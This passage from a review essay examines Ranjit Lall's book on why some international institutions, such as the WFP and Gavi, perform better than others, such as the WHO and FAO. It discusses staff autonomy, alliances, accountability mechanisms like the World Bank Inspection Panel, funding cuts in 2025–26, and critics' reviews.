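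Written rules matter more in both stories than in Lall's statistics. Ingram won by appealing to the rules and then changing them, and a written ban held IFAD back for about two decades.

### The WHO and the funds that donors built beside it

The WHO's founders wanted health experts on its Executive Board to act in a personal capacity, but governments soon pressed them to act as national representatives. Disputes over money did more lasting damage. In 1985 the United States withheld its entire mandatory contribution, a quarter of the regular budget, because a WHO list of essential medicines threatened American drug companies. It then threatened further cuts and won changes that in effect required consensus on the budget.

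Large donors also began giving the WHO more of their money as voluntary contributions for purposes they chose. By 2018–19, mandatory contributions made up only 17 percent of the total. Donors earmarked little for epidemics, and in the five years before the West African Ebola outbreak of 2014, the WHO cut its emergency response unit from 94 staff to 34. It declared an international emergency only after more than 1,000 people had died.

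A shortage of money was only one reason for the delay. Many observers also blamed the WHO for deferring to West African governments that had played down the outbreak. Margaret Chan, then its director-general, later admitted that the WHO had been slow to see that the virus would behave differently than it had in earlier outbreaks in central Africa. More autonomy might not have prevented this error of judgement.

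By then, donors had moved much of their money elsewhere. In the early 2000s they backed Gavi to expand vaccination and the Global Fund to fight AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Lall cites the health scholars Chelsea Clinton and Devi Sridhar, who argue that donors did not trust the WHO with this work, even though those donors had heavily influenced its agenda.

Staff at the new bodies had much more autonomy in practice than the rules gave them. Lall attributes this to their broad alliances and to the difficulty of monitoring how they chose which health programmes to fund. But donors may have created funds whose purposes they already supported. If so, they would have had little reason to interfere and good reason to rate the funds highly, whether or not autonomy helped.

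### Do the tasks explain the difference?

All three poor performers host negotiations between governments, and none of the four good performers does. The cases therefore cannot separate the effect of autonomy from the effect of the kind of work an institution does, a weakness the statistics share. Lall does not match institutions on their tasks, because he treats tasks as a source of autonomy.

The book's best answer comes from studies of food aid, which compare an institution and a government doing similar work. As Lall reports, Christopher Barrett and Kevin Heisey examined aid to 114 countries between 1975 and 1998. The WFP's aid responded strongly to local food shortages, while aid sent directly by the United States hardly responded. Eric Neumayer found that in the 1990s the WFP's aid also followed other signs of need, such as poverty, and had little to do with donors' political interests.

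These studies are also relevant to the premise, which Ege's review could not test, that officials are closer to the mission than states are. In food aid, at least, an agency whose staff drafted the projects matched aid to need more closely than a powerful government did. However, the studies measured where the food went and did not measure how much it helped.

IFAD's experiment also holds the task fairly constant, since it compares agricultural projects within one fund. But other institutions, not governments, supervised the projects that IFAD's staff did not. The experiment shows the value of letting an agency supervise its own projects, which is only part of what Lall means by autonomy. The project ratings also came from IFAD's own evaluation office.

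Lall compares the WHO's smallpox campaign, which ran from 1967 to 1980, with the agency's earlier, failed campaigns against malaria and yaws. The smallpox staff had unusual freedom, partly because US-Soviet relations had improved, and they worked closely with local leaders and vaccinators. They eradicated the disease.

Lall blames those failures partly on an American preference for technical solutions over social and economic reform. But smallpox eradication was also a technical solution, and according to the WHO's official history, smallpox was a good candidate for eradication. Differences between the diseases may explain the different results as much as the staff's freedom does.

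### Money, timing and turf

Much of the money that Lall counts as non-state in his autonomy index originally came from governments. Between 1945 and 1970, about half of the FAO's contributions counted as non-state, and the largest sources of that half were two UN technical assistance funds financed by states. The WFP has received nearly $12 billion in non-state contributions since 2000, of which $6.5 billion came from the European Commission, $2.9 billion from other UN bodies and $1.1 billion from private donors.

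Lall counts international bodies as non-state partners, and his histories give some support for this. For example, UN officials helped the WFP break away from the FAO. But the FAO received plenty of money from such partners while governments were taking control of it. Since the early 1990s, the WHO has drawn an average of 31 percent of its contributions from non-state sources, roughly twice the WFP's recent share. The share of funding from non-state sources is therefore a poor guide to how free an agency's staff are from government control.

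Differences in funding might also explain the results. The Oakland Institute's *Revisiting Rome* notes that the FAO's budget, staff and capacity to do its job shrank, while the WFP's resources grew 20-fold. Lall does not match the agencies on income because autonomy may itself increase income. The FAO's history supports him, since governments took control of it in the 1940s, long before they froze its budget in the 1980s.

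The WFP's history fits Lall's theory less well. In the early 1970s, while still under tight control, it helped get food to 25 million people during a famine in Africa's Sahel region. Governments then gave it an emergency grain reserve and a broader mandate, and its staff gained more influence over policy. Success seems to have come before autonomy in this case, whereas Lall argues that autonomy comes first.

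Officials, as well as governments, did some of the damage. FAO officials repeatedly turned away possible partners because they feared competition and a loss of authority. The WHO insisted on approving the medical programmes of UNICEF, the UN children's agency, and the two became rivals. Lall presents this behaviour as one reason both agencies lacked allies and therefore autonomy. Rogue-agency theorists would also expect officials to protect their territory in this way.

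### The upheavals of 2025 and 2026

Lall's book came out in 2023, so any prediction about these events is an inference from his theory. The theory suggests that governments should find it easiest to abandon or interfere with institutions that perform badly and have few allies.

The WHO's troubles fit this pattern. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to leave the organization, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. Lin (2026), writing for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, reports that the WHO cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by 21 percent, to $4.2 billion. It also lost 2,371 of its 9,401 staff. China became the largest mandatory contributor, but its voluntary donations remained low in 2025, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026).

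Leaving an institution is different from capturing it, however, and a government's departure can raise an agency's score on Lall's index. Suppose an agency receives $100 million in contributions, $30 million of it from non-state donors. If a government that gives $15 million leaves, the non-state share rises from 30 to 35 percent. The agency would score higher on autonomy even though its staff had less money and no new powers.

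UNAIDS has the lowest autonomy score of the seven. The UN Secretary-General proposed closing it by the end of 2026 to save money. Its board unanimously decided on 26 October to keep it, as allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports. *UNAIDS Board Rejects ‘Sunsetting’, Opting Instead For Transformation* (Cullinan, 2026) describes a plan for a smaller "hub", with other UN agencies and the World Bank doing most of the technical work. UNAIDS had already cut its staff from 608 to 294.

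UNAIDS's loss of staff and functions is what Lall's theory would predict for a weak institution. Its survival fits the theory less well, because the threat came from the UN's top official and the governments on its board rejected it. The head of UNAIDS thanked donors, affected countries and activists for fighting to save it, so allies may have helped, as the theory predicts, although UNAIDS scored poorly on Lall's alliance index. In November, UNAIDS (2026) reported that southern African health ministers had warned that disruptive reform could jeopardise the 2030 goal of ending AIDS.

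Cuts at the WFP and Gavi are harder to reconcile with the theory, because both perform well and have many partners. In 2025 the WFP forecast that its funding would fall by about 40 percent from the previous year. That June the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced that the United States would stop funding Gavi until it regained public trust.

Allies had protected IFAD more successfully in the 1980s. When the Reagan administration threatened to leave, IFAD appealed to the US Agency for International Development (USAID) and the Department of Agriculture, which began a lobbying campaign that charities and other development lenders joined. By January 1986 the administration had agreed to keep contributing, with only a modest cut in its share. In 2025 the Trump administration closed USAID, so the international agencies lost an important ally inside the American government just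 as they needed one.

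## Accountability, advice for new institutions, and the reviews

If an institution works best when governments cannot steer it, it may be accountable to nobody. One UN official told Lall that whether institutions can be both effective and accountable is the "million-dollar question of global governance". Lall concedes that government control over policy, the traditional form of accountability, conflicts with the freedom that staff need. But institutions have given people outside governments ways to obtain information, complain and take part in decisions. Lall calls these second-wave accountability mechanisms and argues that they are associated with better performance.

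### Five ways of answering to outsiders

Lall uses "accountable" to mean answering for one's actions to those with a legitimate claim to question them. Theorists disagree about who has such a claim. Some limit it to those who delegated authority to the institution, usually member governments. Others extend it to everyone the institution affects, including a farmer whose land a project floods. Lall's second-wave mechanisms serve this wider group.

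He scores each institution from 0 to 5 on five mechanisms:

| Mechanism | Basic requirement | What earns a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | A policy on public access to information | Disclosure by default, clear limits on secrecy, deadlines, appeals |
| Evaluation | A unit that assesses performance | Independence, published findings, a required response from managers, follow-up |
| Inspection | A way for outsiders to complain of harm | Independence, confidentiality, protection from retaliation, follow-up |
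| Investigation | A way to investigate staff misconduct | Independence, confidentiality, protection from retaliation, follow-up |
| Participation | Some access for outsiders to policymaking | Membership of the governing body, advisory councils, consultation forums, few limits on who may join |

The participation score multiplies the depth of access by its range. Full membership of the governing body is worth 3 points, but if only a few named charities have it, the score is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. A consultation forum open to everyone scores 1, so it ranks higher even if the governing body ignores it and the charities have more influence.

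Lall expects institutions with more autonomous staff to adopt more of these mechanisms, because the alliances and hard-to-monitor work that give staff autonomy also create a demand for accountability. Partners want to know what an institution is doing, and its scandals hurt their reputations too, so they campaign for reform. When the work is hard to monitor, outsiders know little about it and gain more from new forms of oversight. Lall doubts that reform restores governments' control, since governments already have much of the information that outsiders request, such as the minutes of governing bodies.

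He also expects the mechanisms to improve performance. Staff learn what is going wrong from evaluations and complaints, and wider participation brings in more knowledge and makes it harder for one group to dominate. Officials follow the rules more carefully when somebody may expose violations, and governments comply more readily with an institution they consider legitimate.

Autonomy and transparency can still conflict. In 2007 the Global Fund's board tried to publish the documents of the expert panel that reviews grant proposals. The secretariat and the panel opposed the plan, and the board settled for publishing eligible applications while the panel's assessments stayed secret. The staff were defending an information gap that Lall counts as a source of their autonomy.

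### The record since 1960

Lall scored the 54 institutions for every year from 1960, or their founding if later, to 2018. Average scores for transparency, evaluation and investigation rose from 0 to about 3, and those for inspection and participation rose roughly half as much. Evaluation and participation began to spread around 1970, and the other three in the 1990s. The gaps between institutions also widened. The World Bank, IFAD and the International Finance Corporation came close to the maximum total of 25, while the World Trade Organization, the Commonwealth Secretariat and the International Trade Centre never reached 10.

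Alliances and hard-to-monitor tasks both predict higher total accountability scores. Each extra point on the alliance index goes with 2.1 more points of accountability. Institutions that design interventions score 2.1 points higher than those that do not, and the differences for allocating resources and implementing operations are 2.0 and 1.7 points. Lall uses the earliest available alliance figures, so later reforms cannot have produced the alliances. The tasks have no significant link, however, with outsiders' participation in decisions.

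The next table shows the estimated gain in average performance for each extra point of accountability, with de facto autonomy held constant. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5 percent level.

| Mechanism | Plain regression | Two-stage estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 0.12* | 0.26* |
| Evaluation | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Inspection | 0.12* | 0.34* |
| Investigation | 0.01 | 0.71* |
| Participation | 0.14 | 0.61* |
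| Total of all five | 0.04* | 0.12* |

In the plain regression, an increase of one standard deviation in the total (about 5 points) is associated with a gain of about 0.2 in performance, enough to move an institution from the median to the 60th percentile. (The chapter's text gives the gain as 0.04, which is the figure for a single point.) An increase of one standard deviation in de facto autonomy is associated with a gain of about 0.66, roughly three times as large.

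The two-stage method triples the estimate for accountability, to about 0.6 per standard deviation. It also shows no significant effect of performance on accountability, which counts against the idea that successful institutions are more accountable because they have less to hide. But these estimates are fragile, and the one for investigation jumps from 0.01 to 0.71. The method also assumes that alliances and tasks affect ratings only through accountability once autonomy is held constant, and it doesn't account for Lall's own argument that good performance increases autonomy. The plain regression is a safer guide, although it too may reflect the kind of work that donors like, since the five institutions with the highest accountability scores in 2018 were all development lenders.

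Better evidence comes from a 2022 study in which Lall, Dan Honig and Bradley Parks analysed ratings of more than 20,000 individual projects by 12 development agencies. Access-to-information policies were associated with better results only where people could appeal a refusal to an independent body. This fits Lall's view that rules achieve little without enforcement.

### How a dam in India changed the World Bank

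In the 1980s, charities and community groups found that a World Bank–funded dam on India's Narmada River was violating the bank's social and environmental safeguards. They formed a coalition with farmers, tribal associations and human rights activists. Oxfam, the Environmental Defense Fund and other large foreign organisations joined later.

In 1992 an independent review condemned the project, and a leaked internal report showed that the bank's projects in general were getting worse. Some 250 organisations from 37 countries then published an open letter in three leading newspapers, warning that they would press donor countries to slash their contributions if the bank did not withdraw from Narmada. American groups persuaded Congress to threaten funding cuts, and the bank agreed to an access-to-information policy and an Inspection Panel to hear complaints about its projects.

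Researchers who have studied the panel mostly find that it has improved the planning and supervision of projects. Staff now try to prevent complaints, a habit known as "panel-proofing". Access to information can have similar effects. An economist at the Inter-American Development Bank told Lall that a request for information about a Brazilian infrastructure project had exposed a dangerous engineering error, which the builders rushed to correct.

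Of the 24 people Lall interviewed about development lenders, 23 said such mechanisms had improved performance. Fifteen of the 24 were officials, who had reason to speak well of their institutions.

The Narmada campaign supports Lall's claim that partners drive these reforms, but it also shows how much the partners needed a powerful government. The bank gave way after Congress threatened its funding, a tactic the United States had also used against the WHO over essential medicines. Lall could reply that the threat to the bank served its mission, while the threat to the WHO served drug companies. Even so, a bank fully protected from American financial pressure might have kept information secret for longer.

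### Accountable to whom?

Complaint procedures and rights to information partly address the democratic concern. A villager whose government wants a dam is unlikely to stop it through that government's vote at the World Bank, but she can complain to the Inspection Panel. But the panel cannot set the bank's priorities or replace its president. If governments lose influence over those decisions, their voters lose some too, and the second-wave mechanisms give much of that influence to people who are already organised.

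Organised groups have interests of their own. A Global Fund official credited cooperation between staff and the board's civil society delegates with several policy changes, including one that encouraged countries to choose non-governmental organisations as the main recipients of grants. The change may well have improved the programmes, but it also meant that representatives of charities had helped to steer money towards charities. The same official described the delegates as "the secretariat's strongest ally in the governance process", which is awkward because they are supposed to hold the secretariat to account.

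Some institutions attract little attention from such groups. The IMF has no inspection mechanism, and its staff told Lall that this was mostly because it has few close partners in civil society. Yet its loan conditions can affect whole populations. If reform depends on partners, accountability will be strongest where organised groups take an interest, which may not be where people most need it. The mechanisms therefore work better when they supplement accountability to governments than when they replace it.

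### Advice for officials, governments, charities and firms

Lall told the University of Oxford that institutions can be effective only if powerful members are kept from capturing them. He doubts that rewriting the formal rules will prevent capture, and he mostly advises building support.

Lall advises officials to form many close and varied partnerships, publicise their results, and present their proposals in ways that appeal to national interests. He also wants them to raise more money from private donors, investments and fees. His boldest suggestion is that they press for weaker government oversight bodies, staff vetting of proposed agenda items, and majority voting instead of consensus. Rogue-agency theorists fear this, and it is safe only if officials' aims are closer to the institution's mission than governments' aims are. His suggestion also gives procedures more weight than one would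 expect from someone so sceptical of formal rules.

Lall advises governments to treat international institutions like central banks and resist the temptation to interfere. He admits that this is difficult, because stronger written protections will not bind governments. A more practical step is to adopt domestic policies that complement an institution's work, which gives the people who run or benefit from those policies a reason to defend the institution. Governments can also organise others to resist a country that is trying to take over an institution.

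Charities and firms can help international institutions without running projects. Before Gavi's 2020 funding conference, the ONE Campaign, a coalition of charities, arranged hundreds of meetings for activists with American and British legislators and gathered more than 55,000 signatures. Companies that sell products under the (RED) brand have raised over $650 million for the Global Fund since 2006. But business support can be self-interested. The head of the drug company GlaxoSmithKline also campaigned for Gavi, which helps countries buy the kind of vaccines her company makes.

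### Founding a new institution

Founders cannot secure an institution's independence by writing it into the charter, but they still choose its tasks, partners and sources of money. Suppose governments want a new body to fight antibiotic resistance. They could set up a secretariat that hosts annual talks and collects national reports, or a fund that assesses and finances hospital programmes, works with universities and charities, and earns income from an endowment.

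Lall's theory and statistics both suggest that the secretariat's staff would have little freedom, even if the charter gave them control of the agenda and provided for majority voting. The fund's staff would probably have more freedom whatever the charter's terms, as happened at Gavi and the Global Fund.

But a fund cannot do a secretariat's job, and if the problem calls for international limits on antibiotic use in farming, governments have to negotiate them. Lall warns that making an institution's work harder to monitor is usually neither feasible nor desirable, because the new tasks may not serve its purpose. Founders have more freedom to choose its partners and sources of funding. A negotiating secretariat could work with research bodies that supply independent evidence. An endowment would also suit Lall's account of how governments change, since they would pay in at the start, when they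 are most cooperative, and would find it hard to withdraw the money later.

Lall discusses two recent examples, the New Development Bank, founded in 2014 by Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, and the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), founded a year later. Both are based in China, and their formal rules closely resemble those of older development banks. The AIIB approved 108 projects worth $22 billion in its first five years, and the studies Lall cites found that its staff had noticeable autonomy.

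Lall expects the complexity of infrastructure lending to protect the staff of both banks. He is less sure that they can build broad alliances, because China has fewer independent civil society groups than the United States and may distrust foreign ones. The early signs prove little, because his theory implies that governments behave well at first, and China had a particular reason to show restraint while other countries were watching.

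Governments may refuse to create the kind of institution that Lall's theory favours, because the theory implies that complex tasks, strong allies and independent income will make it harder to control later. The more clearly founders foresee their future conflicts, the more reason they have to withhold such advantages, as rich countries did when they barred IFAD from supervising its own projects. Legislators may also reasonably object to spending public money on work they cannot follow.

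Some governments would still have reasons to accept an independent institution. A small country that could never capture the institution loses little by making capture harder. A powerful country might agree if it feared a rival's control more than it valued its own. Agreement seems least likely where one country expects to dominate, although independence would matter most there.

### What reviewers made of the book

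In an endorsement on the publisher's page, the Harvard economist Dani Rodrik writes that Lall's book overturns much of the conventional wisdom about effective international governance. Robert Keohane of Princeton, a leading figure in the neoliberal institutionalism that Lall criticises, calls the argument "original and persuasive" in another. Publishers print endorsements to sell books, so the independent reviews carry more weight.

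Felicity Vabulas (2023), in *The Review of International Organizations*, welcomes the book as a reminder that institutions vary greatly in performance and that many do important work well. Herman Salton, in *International Affairs*, calls it "impressive" and an important step towards understanding the promise and limits of international institutions. Diego Dewar Viscarra (2024) reviewed it for *International Studies Review*.

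Yves Steinebach (2024), a political scientist at the University of Oslo, praises the theory in *Perspectives on Politics* and commends Lall for examining the limits of his data as well as their strengths. His main objection is that the book portrays officials favorably but gives them little attention in its empirical analysis. Officials build the alliances that Lall considers important, and research by Steinebach and others shows that bureaucracies differ in how actively they seek outside support, with some defending their autonomy and others resigning themselves to losing it. Steinebach also points out that institutions with similar autonomy can perform quite differently, and asks why some staff make better use of their freedom.

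Lall argues in the book that alliances mostly grow out of practical needs rather than officials' ambitions, which partly answers Steinebach's point. But the book's histories and statistics do not rule that point out. James Ingram fought to free the WFP from the FAO, while FAO officials turned potential partners away. Even with accountability included, Lall's regressions explain less than 40 percent of the variation in average ratings, so differences between bureaucracies could account for some of the rest.

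In a 2024 review essay, Edward Mansfield notes that little research has examined why performance varies between organisations. He describes Lall's solution as forming alliances and requiring staff to do work that members find hard to monitor. The second part goes further than the book, because Lall warns against changing tasks for this purpose.

Mansfield also looks beyond Lall's argument and asks why stakeholders keep supporting institutions that perform badly. Lall's theory suggests one answer, that a captured institution may still be very useful to the government that captured it. Mansfield also asks how the backlash against globalisation affects international institutions. Lall considers populism and nationalism a greater danger to performance than the rise of authoritarian powers. He hopes that partners will defend institutions, that politicians will explain the benefits and compensate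 those who lose out, and that wider participation will ease resentment. But where voters resent remote officials, giving those officials more freedom could worsen the backlash.

The book is less helpful on Mansfield's point that successful institutions can have harmful and unexpected side effects. Lall judges an institution by progress towards its own goals, so harm to anything outside those goals does not necessarily lower its score. Inspection mechanisms can expose such harm, as the Narmada campaigners wanted, but only after somebody has suffered it and complained.
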